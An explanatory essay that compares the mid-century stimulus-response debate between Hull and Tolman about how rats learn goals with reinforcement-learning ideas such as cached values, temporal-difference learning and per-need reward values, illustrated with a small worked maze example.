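# Cached predictions in reinforcement-learning agents and the stimulus-response debate about goals

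## The maze dispute and the reinforcement-learning terms

The stimulus-response debate was a dispute among psychologists, at its height from the 1930s to the 1950s, about what an animal learns when it learns its way to food. Stimulus-response (S-R) theorists held that learning strengthens links between stimuli and responses and stores no knowledge of outcomes. On this view, a trained rat turns right at a junction because turning right there has led to food before. Opponents of S-R theory held that the rat learns how the places in the maze connect and uses that knowledge to find its way. Gleitman (1963) asked in *Place-Learning* whether the animal has learned "a sequence of movements or some kind of map."

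Reinforcement learning raises the same question about machines. In this branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The agent is often a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers that training adjusts. Such agents store predictions, such as how much reward will follow from their current position, and a stored prediction can make a habit look like foresight. A rat or a trained network that reaches a goal may have learned what leads where, or only what to do. Either kind of learning is enough to reach the goal by the usual route, so psychologists trained rats on one arrangement of a maze and tested them on another.

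### What the two theories predicted

Clark Hull gave the fullest version of S-R theory in *Principles of Behavior* (1943). As Goodman (2021) explains in *Place vs. Response Learning*, Hull's central quantity was habit strength, the capacity of a stimulus to set off a response. When a hungry rat eats, its hunger falls, which strengthens the link between the stimuli that were present and the response it has just made. With enough repetitions, the stimuli set off the response automatically. Food strengthens this link but is not represented in it. (Hull also proposed a subtler mechanism, the anticipatory goal response, a fragment of eating that comes to occur before the rat reaches the food.) On this theory, rats should learn a simple maze fastest when the same turn always leads to food. If an experimenter blocked the practised route, a rat that had only habits could only repeat its old movements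 or try whichever opening most resembled the old one.

Edward Tolman, at Berkeley, thought that rats link stimuli to other stimuli, such as a junction to a corridor and that corridor to food. Enough of these links make up what Tolman later called a cognitive map, stored knowledge of how places or events are connected, which the animal can use for goals and routes that have never brought reward. Tolman's followers therefore expected rats to learn fastest when the food stayed in one place, whichever way they had to turn to reach it, and to take a short cut they had never run. Tolman also held that maps differ in breadth. A rat with a narrow "strip-map" knows little beyond a single route, so when that route closes it does no better than a rat acting from habit. This makes the theory hard to refute, since Tolman could count a successful short cut as evidence against Hull and attribute a missed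 one to a narrow map.

### The sunburst maze

The best-known test of the short-cut prediction is *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut* (1946), in which Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish admitted that Tolman's theory, as usually stated, was hard to tell from an S-R theory. If "this rat expects food at location L" means only that a hungry rat, put back on the path where it was trained, will run down it, then an expectation is just a response tendency under another name. They proposed a stricter definition, under which a rat expects food at L if, when the trained path is blocked and several others lead away from it, the rat takes the one that points straight at L. This still defines expectation by behaviour, but by behaviour the rat has never practised.

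They then tested whether any rats met it. Fifty-six female rats learned to cross a round table, enter a walled alley on the far side, and follow a raised path that turned left, right and right again before a straight stretch to the food. The only light in the room was a five-watt lamp just behind the food box. After four days, when each rat had made five complete runs, the experimenters removed the box and everything beyond the alley, blocked the alley, and fanned 18 new paths around the table at ten-degree intervals. Twelve of these were six feet long. The six on the far left were only two feet long because the room was too small. Path 6 ended four inches from where the entrance to the food box had been.

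Three rats made no choice within six minutes. Of the other 53, 19 (36%) ran to the end of path 6. An even spread over the twelve long paths would have put four or five rats there. Another 9% chose one of the two paths closest to the blocked alley, which a rat repeating its old response would have been most likely to take. Tolman and colleagues compared the successful rats to someone who has read the sign "There is bread in the kitchen" and believes it. The direction that person walks depends on where they are standing, so the belief isn't tied to any particular movement. Someone who knew only certain corridors to the kitchen couldn't find it once those corridors were shut.

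One objection is that the rats may simply have run towards the lamp. The experimenters replied that the lamp had shone head-on along the last stretch of the training route, whereas its light met path 6 at an angle of 50 degrees. The angles on the neighbouring paths were 40 and 60 degrees, so rats drawn by the light should have chosen those paths nearly as often, but only five rats chose either of them.

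The bigger problem is replication. Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, gathered 13 published studies containing 47 experiments, including the original, and found that subjects preferred the short cut at an above-chance rate in only 17% of them. In 32% they preferred a path right beside the trained one, which is roughly what a habit would produce, and in 26% they had no preference. The lamp does not seem to explain the 1946 result, since subjects favoured a path towards a light in only 6% of the experiments, and those subjects were all human. But the original experimenters never moved the lamp away from the food, so it can't be ruled out in their case. Duvelle and Grieves also point to the original scoring, in which a rat that chose one of the short left-hand paths got another try and only its later choice counted. No single flaw explains why the original result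 differs from later ones, and two close copies of the apparatus and training schedule produced no short-cutting.

They conclude that the maze is a poor test of map use, but that the wider theory of cognitive maps survives because much other behavioural and neural evidence supports it. That seems right. The 36% figure is an outlier and therefore weak evidence. The definition has lasted better, because it ties the claim that an animal expects a goal to what the animal does when it can no longer reach the goal in the way it has practised.

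### Place learners against response learners

The same three psychologists published a second experiment in 1946 that tested the two theories against each other. They used a cross-shaped maze, with rats starting from the north arm on some trials and the south arm on others. For the place learners, the food stayed in one arm, say the west, so a rat had to turn right from one start and left from the other. For the response learners, the food moved with the start so that the same turn was always correct. Whyte (2009), in *An Assessment of Response, Direction, and Place Learning by Rats*, reports that every place learner reached the target of ten trials in a row without an error, but only three of the eight response learners did so within 72 trials. Tolman's group concluded that heading for the goal is "simpler and more primitive" than making a fixed turn.

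This result was hard to explain with S-R theory, which implied that the response learners had the easier task. They had only one turn to learn, and reward always followed it. For the place learners, reward strengthened right turns on some trials and left turns on others. A place learner could in principle have formed two habits, one for the view from each start, but it is hard to see why two habits would form faster than one.

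An S-R theorist could reply that "turn right" is too narrow an idea of a response, since running towards a window is also a response and the window is a stimulus. Goodman makes much the same point about mazes with one conspicuous landmark, where a rat that seems to know a place may only have learned to approach an object. The reply is fair, but once approaching a landmark counts as a response, S-R theory no longer predicts which group will do better. It still rules out a rat using the arrangement of several objects to find a spot that no single object marks.

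### Why neither side won

Other laboratories soon got the opposite result. In 1948 Hugh Blodgett, a former student of Tolman's, and Kenneth McCutchan ran rats from a fixed start to a fixed food arm, so the rats could reach the food equally well by habit or by knowing where it was. The surroundings were plain except for a single reflecting disc. Blodgett and McCutchan then moved the disc to the other side of the room. A rat steering by the disc should have switched arms, but most rats kept making the turn they had practised.

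The difference lay largely in what the rats could see. Goodman reads the studies that followed as showing that place learning is faster when the room around the maze is full of distinct objects, and response learning is faster when the room is bare. The amount of practice matters too. Whyte describes a 1996 experiment in which Mark Packard and James McGaugh trained rats from one start arm and then released them from the opposite one. After 28 trials, most rats went to the place where the food had been. After another 28, most made the turn they had learned, which took them to the wrong arm. The psychologist Frank Restle had concluded in 1957 that rats use whatever relevant cues they have and are not by nature either place learners or response learners. Later brain research fits his conclusion. Place learning depends mainly on the hippocampus and response learning on part of the striatum, so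 one animal can do both.

The more successful rats in the 1946 experiment also may not have learned a place. They always left the junction of the cross-shaped maze in the same compass direction, so a rule such as "go west" would have worked as well as knowing where the food was. Blodgett and two colleagues tested these possibilities separately in 1949 by sliding a T-shaped maze to different positions in the room. The rats that had only the place to go by made the most errors, and those that could use a constant direction made the fewest. A 2003 study that Whyte summarises found the same result when the experimenters slid the maze sideways. When they rotated it instead, rats learned the place as quickly as a turn or a direction, perhaps because the starting points now looked different from one another. The 1946 comparison is therefore good evidence against the rats having learned a single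 fixed turn, but weaker evidence that they had learned a map.

### The terms of reinforcement learning

Much of this dispute was about what "response" and "expectation" should cover. The corresponding terms in reinforcement learning have exact definitions, which a very small maze can illustrate. From the start S, going left leads through corridor L to food box F, and going right leads through corridor R to water box W. A run ends at either box.

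A *state* is the agent's situation at a given moment. Here that is just its location, so the maze has five states. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state. At S it can go left or right, and in the corridors it can only go on. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions in each state, such as "at S, go left". A *reward* is a number the agent receives. In this maze it receives 10 on entering F, 1 on entering W, and 0 on entering any other state. The *discount factor*, usually written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward is multiplied for each step of delay, so later rewards count for less. Here it is 0.9, so food two steps away is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1 now.

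The *value* of a state is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from that state onwards if it follows its policy. Textbooks differ on whether to include the reward of the state itself. In this maze the value does include it, which gives the rule

V(s) = r(s) + γV(s′),

where r(s) is the reward in state s and s′ is the state that comes next under the policy. At the two boxes nothing comes next, so the value is simply the reward. The other values follow by working backwards, here for an agent that goes left at S:

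| State | Reward | Next state | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| F (food) | 10 | none | 10 |
| L | 0 | F | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| W (water) | 1 | none | 1 |
| R | 0 | W | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| S (start) | 0 | L | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 |

Values depend on the policy as well as on the maze. If the agent chose by coin toss at S, the value of S would drop to 0.9 × (9 + 0.9)/2, or about 4.5, even with the boxes and rewards unchanged.

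Actions have values too. At S, going left is worth 8.1 and going right is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A *model-free* agent stores these values, or only the policy they support, and acts on them directly. It compares 8.1 with 0.81 and goes left. The stored 8.1 is a *cached value*, and it includes no record of the outcomes that produced it. It would be the same if the left turn led in a single step to a box worth 9. A *model-based* agent stores what leads to what (left from S to L, from L to F, and so on) together with the rewards, and computes the consequences of each action when it has to choose. It also gets 8.1 and 0.81 and goes left. While the maze stays as it was in training, an observer couldn't tell the two agents apart by their behavior.

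Tolman's rat closely matches the model-based agent. Hull's rat matches a model-free agent that stores only a policy, since "at S, go left" is in effect an S-R link. A model-free agent that stores values also has predictions, which Hull's habits lack. Its cached values predict an amount of reward but not that the reward will be food, so it still has far less information than a rat with a map.

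## Hull's account: an anticipatory response stands in for the goal

Hull knew that turning habits alone could not explain everything real rats do. A hungry rat whose way is blocked tries other routes to the same place, and after some runs through a new maze it stops groping and moves as if toward a goal. Hull wanted to explain this without assuming that the rat stores knowledge of outcomes. He proposed that the rat makes an anticipatory goal response, a fragment of eating that occurs before it reaches the food. This response produces a sensation that helps select the next movement.

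Gondra (2009), who worked from Hull's manuscripts, reports that Hull reached this idea in 1930 while trying to explain "goal attraction", a principle of the Gestalt psychologists, who thought that animals grasp a problem as a whole rather than solve it by adding up associations. Hull had devised other parts of the theory in 1925 and 1926 while analysing Wolfgang Köhler's experiments on problem-solving apes, so he was working from the start on the cases that seemed hardest for a theory of habits.

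### How a chain of responses can carry knowledge

In *Knowledge and Purpose as Habit Mechanisms* (1930), Hull imagined an animal that responds to each of a series of events that always happen in the same order. Every response produces a sensation, for example from the muscles. The sensation from the first response is still present when the second event evokes the second response, so that sensation becomes linked to the second response. After some repetitions, the first event can set off the whole series of responses even if the later events never happen. The animal now carries "a kind of replica" of that piece of the world, and Hull thought the animal knows the world in this sense.

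The replica can also run faster than the original. If the last event is an injury and the last response is flight, the animal may flee before the injury comes. Hull counted this as foresight. The animal reacts to a present sensation that has taken the place of the future event.

Most responses in such a series do nothing except trigger the next one. Hull called them pure stimulus acts and expected them to shrink, since a slight movement can trigger the next response as well as a large one. He cited cats that Edward Thorndike had let out of a box only when they scratched themselves. With practice, the scratch shrank to a quick wave of the paw.

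Pure stimulus acts can also drop out. Someone who has worked out 49 × 67 on paper may answer 3283 without the working if asked again soon. Hull explained this by stimuli, such as hunger, that persist through a whole series of responses. Hunger is present at every step, so it becomes linked to every response, and Hull guessed that the links are strongest near the end. In one of his examples, the next response in line has a strength of 4, half from the preceding sensation and half from the persisting stimulus. A later response is supported only by the persisting stimulus but has a strength of 5, so it comes first and the responses in between drop out.

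### The fragment of eating

For a hungry rat the last response in the series is eating, which it can't do without food. It can salivate, though, and perhaps make slight chewing movements, while it runs. Hull wrote R_G for the whole response to the goal and r_G for a part of it that needs no food and does not interfere with running. The sensation that r_G produces is s_G. Hull gave the derivation most formally in his 1936 presidential address to the American Psychological Association, printed as *Mind, Mechanism, and Adaptive Behavior* (1937):

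1. Hunger lasts throughout the run, so it forms links with every act on the route and with eating.
2. A link to eating is also a link to the parts of eating. Hunger therefore comes to evoke r_G at every point on the route, long before the food.
3. Wherever r_G occurs, it produces s_G, so s_G accompanies every act on the route.
4. The run ends in food, which strengthens the links between each act and the stimuli that accompanied it. One of those stimuli is s_G.
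5. On later runs s_G helps to evoke the acts that lead to food, and the food evokes the full response of which r_G was a part.

The result is a loop in which a response that food once caused now helps bring the rat to food. Either hunger or cues in the maze can start the loop. *Clark Hull*, a teaching text from the University of Texas at El Paso, describes the loop in a maze, where one stretch evokes r_G, s_G evokes the next movement, and that movement brings the rat to a new stretch, which evokes r_G again. On Hull's account, the rat has only learned responses, one of which comes from eating, though an observer might say it believes a right turn leads to food.

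Hull used r_G to explain purposes rather than to do without them. In *The Concept of the Habit-Family Hierarchy and Maze Learning* (1934), he called it "the physical substance of goal or directive ideas." By 1937 he was using it to define purposive terms. He defined a goal, for instance, as the rewarding state of affairs towards which an animal's r_G can direct its behaviour. An animal strives when, after meeting an obstacle, it tries different courses of action that are all prompted by the same r_G. Hull also suggested that a machine built from inorganic parts to follow the same few principles would show the same purposive behaviour, which would settle whether such behaviour needs anything beyond physical causes.

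In the simplest case, however, s_G adds little to the explanation. If a rat is always hungry in the maze and always finds the same food, hunger accompanies every act just as s_G does and could evoke the same acts. s_G is needed only when it varies separately from the drive, as when a rat reaches a familiar goal under a new need, or when the same hunger can lead to two different foods. The best evidence for r_G would have to come from such cases.

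### The goal gradient and the habit family

Hull used his most ambitious derivation, from 1934, to explain how a rat could switch to a better route that it had never taken in a particular place.

The derivation uses two ideas. The first is the *goal gradient*: reward strengthens an act more the closer the act is to the goal. At a junction, the first step of a short route is nearer to the food than the first step of a long one, so each successful run by the short route strengthens its first step more. (Discounting has a similar effect in reinforcement learning.) In the second part of the paper, Hull gave figures for this effect with two routes, 10 and 38 units long. Each run added 4.28 units of strength at the junction for the short route and only 0.96 for the long one. The first step of the short route would therefore eventually become stronger even if the rat took that route only a quarter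 as often as the long one.

A *habit family* is a set of different action sequences that start from the same stimulus and end in the same response. For example, someone who comes to a pool on a footpath can walk round it to the left or to the right and end up back on the path. When the animal prefers some members, usually the shorter ones, to others, the family is a *habit-family hierarchy*. Hull assumed that rats acquire many such families early in life by running about in open space. All members of a family end in the same goal response, so the same fragment of that response, r_G, comes to occur along all of them and links them.

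Suppose that a rat already has a family with a long route and a short one. From earlier experience, s_G excites the first act of the short route with a strength of 8 and the first act of the long route with a strength of 4. In a new place and under a different drive, the rat happens to reach the goal by the long route, then does so a few more times. During these runs r_G begins to occur earlier, until it occurs at the start and becomes linked to what the rat perceives there. The next time the rat pauses at the start, the new surroundings evoke r_G, r_G produces s_G, and s_G excites both first acts. Since 8 is more than 4, the rat sets off by the short route, which it has never taken in this place.

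The rat has connected a new starting point to an old sensation, which already makes it more likely to take the shorter route. It has not used a map, compared the lengths of the routes or worked out where they lead.

Hull noted that runs by the long route also create direct links between the new surroundings and the first act of that route, which he saw as a complication. In some experiments the rat also learned that a door on the short route was closed. It had to run past the closed door into a dead end and come back before it found the door open and could get to the food. Later the experimenters left the door open from the beginning and watched whether the rat would go straight in. Hull gave the following illustrative sums for these cases.

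| Experience in the new place | Long route | Short route | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new links counted | 4 | 8 | Short |
| A few runs by the long route | 4 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 5 | 8 | Short |
| Moderate training, short route closed on the way out | 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 | 8 − 1 = 7 | Short |
| Much more of the same training | 4 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 7 | 8 − 4 = 4 | Long |
| The same, with a buzzer just before the choice | 7 − 2 = 5 | 4 + 2 = 6 | Short |

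The third and fourth rows match results that Hull already knew. Two experimenters had found that their rats usually went straight in, and a third, Valentine, that rats kept running into the dead end for a long time before all of them stopped. Hull chose numbers that produced each outcome, so neither result tests his account much. His sums leave as much freedom to fit the results as Tolman's narrow and broad maps do.

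Unlike the other rows, the last row is a prediction of something that nobody had reported. Pavlov had shown that a sudden disturbance weakens an active response and temporarily revives one that the animal has learned to suppress. Hull therefore expected a buzzer to make a rat that always takes the long way switch to the short one, but only briefly. A rat with a map would have no obvious reason to do that.

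### Was it really transfer without a map?

Hull's example from real animals gives his theory very little support. An experimenter named Johnson had trained three dogs, two of them blind almost from birth, to open a box of food by lifting a latch. He then turned the box so that the door was at a different corner. When he turned it a second time, the blind dogs were still going the long way round, past the door's two earlier positions, after 44 and 47 trials. The sighted dog took the direct way after its seventh trial. Hull argued that the sighted dog had built up a good habit family by running about freely and that the blind dogs had not. But the sighted dog could also see the box, which could explain the difference, and there were only three dogs.

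The derivation itself has a problem because it includes only one family. A rat that has run about freely has found food in every direction, and r_G belongs to eating in general, so its sensation, s_G, should have links to short runs north, south, east and west. When s_G occurs in a new maze, nothing in it indicates which short run leads to the food there. Hull also allowed for fragments of responses other than eating, including the movements just before it, and these might differ from one place to another. An S-R theorist could use them to pick out the right family, but the mediator would then have to carry information about direction as well as food, and would do much of what a map does.

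If that problem has a solution, Hull had an answer to short-cut experiments twelve years before Tolman's group published the sunburst maze. Hull thought that a rat becomes "oriented" in a maze when r_G forms a link with the cues at the start. From then on, the rat should favour any alley that points towards the food, because such an alley looks like the start of a short route in its habit family. Hull drew the odd conclusion that rats should enter blind alleys that point at the food more often as training goes on, at least for a while, until frustration at the dead ends makes them stop. A rat that took the path pointing at the food in the sunburst maze would meet Tolman's definition of expecting food there, but it would also be doing what Hull's theory predicts, so that choice alone can't show which theory is right.

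Hull also proposed tests that varied how rats were raised. In one, rats would grow up in the dark in hammocks, with their legs on small treadmills, so that they could exercise without travelling. If habit families come from running in open space, these rats should transfer poorly between routes. But someone who thinks rats learn maps might expect the same result, since these rats would have had little chance to learn how places connect.

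### Deutsch's objection

The most damaging objection to r_G as an expectation of a particular goal concerned rewards that change. In *The Inadequacy of the Hullian Derivations of Reasoning and Latent Learning* (1956), J. Anthony Deutsch argued that Hull's derivations treat a changed reward like a withdrawn one. If a rat finds a different reward from the usual one at the end of a route, Hull reasons that r_G has failed and will weaken. But the rat has still received a reward, and by Hull's own rules a reward strengthens the links to whatever the rat was doing just before, which included making r_G. The different reward should therefore maintain r_G.

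Hull's 1937 account of disappointment is open to the same objection. He was explaining an experiment from the 1920s in which Otto Tinklepaugh secretly replaced the food his monkeys had learned to expect with another that they normally ate. The monkeys tended to refuse the new food. Hull reasoned that the monkey arrives with r_G for the usual food already active. Because that food is missing, the full response to it can't occur, and this frustration weakens the tendency to make that response. The weakening spreads to other responses active at the time, including the response to the new food. Hull assumed that the response to the new food was barely strong enough to occur in the first place, so once it is weakened, the monkey refuses the food.

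The derivation works only because of that last assumption. A monkey that refuses the new food gets no reward, so nothing strengthens the old r_G. But if the new food is good enough for a hungry monkey to eat, eating it should strengthen the r_G that belongs to the old food. After enough trials, the r_G for one food would reliably precede another food, and the animal could no longer use it to predict which food was coming.

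One S-R reply is that the new food has its own response, with its own fragment, which should in time also move forward and compete with the old one. Hull had noted that the amount and quality of a dog's saliva vary with the situation, so the fragments might really differ. But this process would be slow, and the monkeys reacted as soon as they found the wrong food. Abram Amsel, another S-R theorist, proposed in the late 1950s that missing an expected reward provokes a frustration reaction that is unpleasant in itself, which would account for the immediate reaction. S-R theorists would then have to explain why a food the monkey likes should count as a missing reward, and r_G does not explain this unless it is specific to one food. Deutsch's objection therefore casts serious doubt on Hull's account of how r_G could come to stand for one food and not another, although r_G could still signal that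 food of some kind is near.

### Looking for r_G

Hull described r_G as a real movement or secretion, and experimenters could try to record it. He admitted in 1934 that psychologists knew very little about such responses apart from salivation, so salivation became the usual measure. If r_G guides an animal towards food, salivation should begin before the action it guides. It should also be present whenever the action is, at least if salivation is the part of eating that guides the action.

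Robert Rescorla and Richard Solomon reviewed the recordings in *Two-Process Learning Theory* (1967) and found no consistent order between salivation and lever-pressing. Salivation tended to come first when dogs had to wait before a press would bring food, but pressing tended to start first when food depended on a fixed interval or a run of presses. Rescorla and Solomon concluded that the salivation and the pressing probably do not cause each other, and that both reflect some state of the brain. Recordings of thirsty rats, whose licking and bar-pressing were highly correlated and came in irregular bursts, also fit that reading. However, either a mediator or a shared cause could produce such a correlation.

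The strongest evidence against salivation as the stand-in for the goal came in 1964, when Gaylord Ellison and Jerzy Konorski separated salivation from the action. They gave dogs two signals in a row. During the first, the dog had to press a lever several times to bring on the second, after which food came without the dog having to do anything more. The dogs pressed during the first signal with very little salivation, then salivated during the second without pressing.

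Other experimenters got a less clean result with a similar procedure. In *Effect of Food-Satiation and Food-Deprivation upon the Conditioned Reflexes*, Miyata and Soltysik (1971) noted that their dogs had salivated a fair amount during the first signal. Five dogs had learned to press a lever 14 times while a metronome ticked, after which a buzzer sounded and food arrived. The experimenters then fed the dogs until they refused to eat and started the metronome again. Nearly all the dogs still pressed, more slowly and less vigorously, but they rarely salivated. In one dog, salivation fell dramatically on the first trial after the meal, while pressing hardly changed.

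Longer fasting evidently increased both salivation and pressing. Over several days without their daily meal, the dogs salivated more and more to the signals but took about the same time to make the 14 presses. When Miyata and Soltysik gave two of the dogs 30 seconds to press as often as they liked, however, pressing rose too, from 37 presses to 50 in one dog and from 36 to 47 in the other. But the satiated dogs kept pressing with almost no salivation, so salivation can't be what keeps the pressing going.

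An S-R theorist could respond to this result in two ways. The first is that the dogs may have been pressing from habit, which needs no r_G. Miyata and Soltysik considered this unlikely for sounds heard at a distance, and suggested instead that the metronome had come to evoke a brief hunger after more than 600 trials with hungry dogs. The second is that salivation was the wrong fragment to measure, since the dogs might have been making chewing movements or some unrecorded gland might have been active. No experiment can rule out every possible fragment, but each failure to find one makes the claim less informative.

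One experiment came close to ruling out movement as the mediator. In 1962 Solomon and Lucille Turner taught dogs to press a panel to avoid a shock when a light came on. They then paralysed the dogs with curare and played two tones, only one of which came before a shock. Once the dogs had recovered, they pressed the panel when they heard that tone and mostly ignored the other. They could not have made any relevant movement while learning about the tones, so the feel of a movement can't have linked the tone to the panel press. This makes a muscular r_G look unnecessary, although the experiment used shock rather than food, and curare does not stop the heart or the glands from responding.

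### Moving the mediator inside the animal

By the time of these results, S-R theorists had already begun to change the mediator. Kenneth Spence, Hull's former student and closest ally, kept r_G but gave it a different job in *Behavior Theory and Conditioning* (1956). Spence treated it as a conditioned response, learned in the goal box in the way that Pavlov's dogs learned to salivate to a signal, and let it determine how strongly the prospect of reward motivates the animal. Spence called this incentive motivation, K, and combined it with habit H and drive D to give the strength of a response, E:

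E = H × (D + K).

On this version, a rat that finds food in a goal box will run faster because K has risen, even if its habits are unchanged. Rats that have eaten in the box before their first run to it should run faster on that trial. Spence could explain a choice between two alleys by saying that one looks more like the place where the rat has eaten, so it evokes a stronger r_G. This is simpler than Hull's account and avoids much of Deutsch's objection, since K does not have to specify a particular food. But it also gives up much of what Hull had hoped for, because the mediator now measures how much reward is likely, as a cached value does, and little is left in it that could be called a goal idea.

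Hobart Mowrer went further in *Learning Theory and Behavior* (1960). Mowrer thought that learning attaches emotions, chiefly hope and fear, to stimuli, including the sensations of the animal's own movements. On this view, a rat turns left because the feeling of starting to turn left arouses hope, and no link from stimulus to response has to form. But a movement produces sensations only once it has begun, so the theory needs something else to explain why the rat begins that movement rather than another. Mowrer turned to images of movements the animal has not yet made, which are very different from Hull's twitches and secretions.

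Charles Osgood used a similar mediator to explain the meaning of words. In *Method and Theory in Experimental Psychology* (1953), he proposed that a word such as "spider" comes to evoke a fragment of a person's response to real spiders, and that this fragment is what the word means to that person. Osgood later allowed that the fragment might be an event in the brain without outward movement. It would still follow the laws of conditioning, but researchers could not record it as they record saliva, with a tube in the cheek.

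Hull had already considered, in a footnote to the 1930 paper, whether a pure stimulus act might shrink to nothing and leave only a "neural vestige" to do its work. He thought this "conceivable though hardly probable", and added that his hypothesis would fit either way. So finding salivation, or failing to find it, is not evidence for or against the hypothesis.

By Hull's own standards this was a real weakness, though not necessarily a reason to reject the account. In *The Conflicting Psychologies of Learning* (1935), he insisted that a scientific theory must yield specific predictions about experiments, and he gave a failed prediction of his own as an example. His theory of memorising lists implied that caffeine would reduce the extra difficulty of the items in the middle. In his experiment, the middle items turned out slightly harder with caffeine, and Hull concluded that one of his assumptions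 was probably wrong. He did allow assumptions that could not be observed directly. In 1937 he pointed out that nobody in Galileo's time could directly observe the planets circling the sun, but that Galileo had supported the idea by finding the phases of Venus that it implied. By the same standard, a mediator in the brain is acceptable provided that it leads to predictions that could fail.

Hull's account does lead to some predictions, as long as the mediator, r_G, behaves like a conditioned response. It has to form a link with a cue when the two occur together near a reward, move back towards the start over repeated runs, and weaken when the reward stops. If a rat learns something new about the far end of a maze without running the route again, and then immediately chooses differently at the start, the S-R theorist has to find some resemblance between the cues at the two ends that could have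 carried r_G from one to the other. That explanation becomes hard to sustain if the experimenter has made the two ends look different.

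## Cached values and learned states as modern mediators

A model-free agent's cached values mediate between its state and its action, as r_G does in Hull's theory, and the agent learns them by a rule simple enough to work through by hand. Richer stores of the same general kind can produce behaviour that looks like foresight. They support the view that much goal-seeking needs only mediators, although some hold so much information that they are hard to distinguish from a map.

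### How value spreads back from the food

The rule comes from *temporal-difference (TD) learning*, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed from the 1970s onwards. Niv, in *Reinforcement learning in the brain*, traces it to a model of Pavlovian conditioning that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. In their model, an animal learns only when an event differs from what it expected, and a whole trial counts as one event. TD learning makes this comparison at every moment, so the learner can also learn from a change in its expectations before any reward arrives.

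After each step from a state s to the next state s′, the agent computes a *prediction error*, δ (delta):

δ = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s).

It then changes the stored value by a fraction of that error:

V(s) ← V(s) + ηδ.

Here η (eta) is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. The first two terms of δ are the reward in s and the discounted value of the state the agent has just reached. If they add up to more than the old V(s), the old value was too low. The agent doesn't need to predict where s leads, because it updates V(s) after reaching the next state.

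Take the small maze again, with food worth 10 on the left, water worth 1 on the right and a discount factor of 0.9. Suppose that every stored value starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.5. At S the agent stores a value for each action, written Q(S, left) and Q(S, right). It updates these in the same way, using the value of the best action in the next state (a method known as Q-learning). Repeated runs to the left then give these values:

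| Runs to the left | Q(S, left) | V(L) | V(F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.25 | 7.50 |
| 3 | 1.01 | 4.50 | 8.75 |
| 5 | 4.05 | 7.31 | 9.69 |
| 10 | 7.66 | 8.90 | 9.99 |
| 20 | 8.10 | 9.00 | 10.00 |

On the first run, the food raises only the value of F. On the second, the agent steps from L into F, whose stored value is now 5, so the error at L is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and V(L) rises by half of that. The value of going left at S doesn't change until the third run. The values settle at V(F) = 10, V(L) = 9 and Q(S, left) = 8.1. The corresponding values on the right settle in the same way at 1, 0.9 and 0.81, so an agent that has tried both sides often enough goes left.

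This process closely resembles r_G, though the comparison is an interpretation, not an established line of influence. Both begin at the food and come to occur earlier and earlier on the route, and both affect the animal's choice once they reach the start. A stored value can also reinforce actions, as a reward does. Niv describes *actor-critic* agents, in which the critic learns values and the actor learns which actions to take. When the agent moves to a place with a higher value, the positive prediction error immediately strengthens that move, even if the food is still some way off.

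Unlike r_G, value in TD learning can spread along the route without lasting hunger, because it passes from each state to the one before it.

TD learning also has better physiological support than r_G, which experimenters looked for in saliva with little success. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz's laboratory recorded from monkeys' dopamine neurons. As Niv recounts, the neurons first fired when the monkey received juice or a piece of apple. Once a tone or light regularly preceded the reward, they fired at the signal and stopped firing at the reward. If the reward didn't arrive, they paused when it was due. When an earlier signal reliably preceded the first one, the firing moved to the earlier signal. The prediction error δ behaves the same way, so these recordings are good evidence for the learning rule. They are less direct evidence for stored values, since the neurons track prediction errors.

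A cached value is unlike r_G in what it specifies. It is a single number, so it works more like Spence's K, the general pull of an expected reward. *Appetitive Pavlovian-instrumental transfer* is evidence for such a pull. In this effect, which Dayan describes in *Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2001), an animal working for one reward works faster when it meets a signal for reward, even a completely different one. Dayan points out that standard reinforcement learning does not account for how fast or forcefully an animal acts, so a cached value would need a further rule to explain the effect.

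Other evidence requires something more specific than a single cached value. Dayan describes an experiment in which Kent Berridge and Jay Schulkin gave rats sugar and salt solutions, one flavoured bitter and the other sour. They then made the rats need salt badly for the first time in their lives. When offered the two flavours in plain water, the rats preferred the one that had come with salt. A single cached value could not have changed in this way until the rats had tasted the salt again in their new condition.

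### A separate value for each need

One way to solve this problem without a map is to keep several cached values for each state. In the model that Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, proposed, the agent learns one value for each kind of reward by the usual TD rule:

δᵢ = rᵢ(s) + γVᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s).

The subscript i marks the kind of reward, such as food or water. When the agent has to choose, it multiplies each value by its current need for that reward, mᵢ, and adds the results:

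V(s) = Σ mᵢVᵢ(s).

In the small maze, going left has a food value of 8.1 and a water value of 0. Going right has a food value of 0 and a water value of 0.81. An agent whose needs for food and water are both 1 compares 8.1 with 0.81 and goes left. If it then eats until its need for food drops to 0, the comparison becomes 0 against 0.81 and it goes right on the next run. It would switch as soon as its need for food fell below 0.1. The agent does this without any record that the right turn leads to R or that R leads to W, though an observer might say it remembered where the water was.

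Millidge and colleagues used this model to explain a later experiment on salt. Rats learned that one lever came out before a sweet solution reached their mouths and another before an unpleasantly salty one. After injections that mimicked severe salt deprivation, the rats immediately approached the salt lever. A simulated agent with one value per lever kept avoiding the salt lever, while an agent with a separate value for salt approached it at once, like the rats. Millidge and colleagues had to assume that the agent tracks salt before it has ever needed any. That is plausible for salt, which animals need to survive, but less so for an arbitrary goal that an experimenter invents. The model can adjust immediately only to changes in needs for which it already keeps a separate value.

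Separate values also partly answer Deutsch's objection that a different reward would maintain r_G. The objection also applies to a single cached value, since an equally good reward of another kind produces no prediction error. With separate values, replacing the food in F with equally good water produces a negative error for food and a positive one for water on the first run. For a swap between two foods to produce such errors, as with the monkeys that refused a substitute for the food they expected, each food would need its own store.

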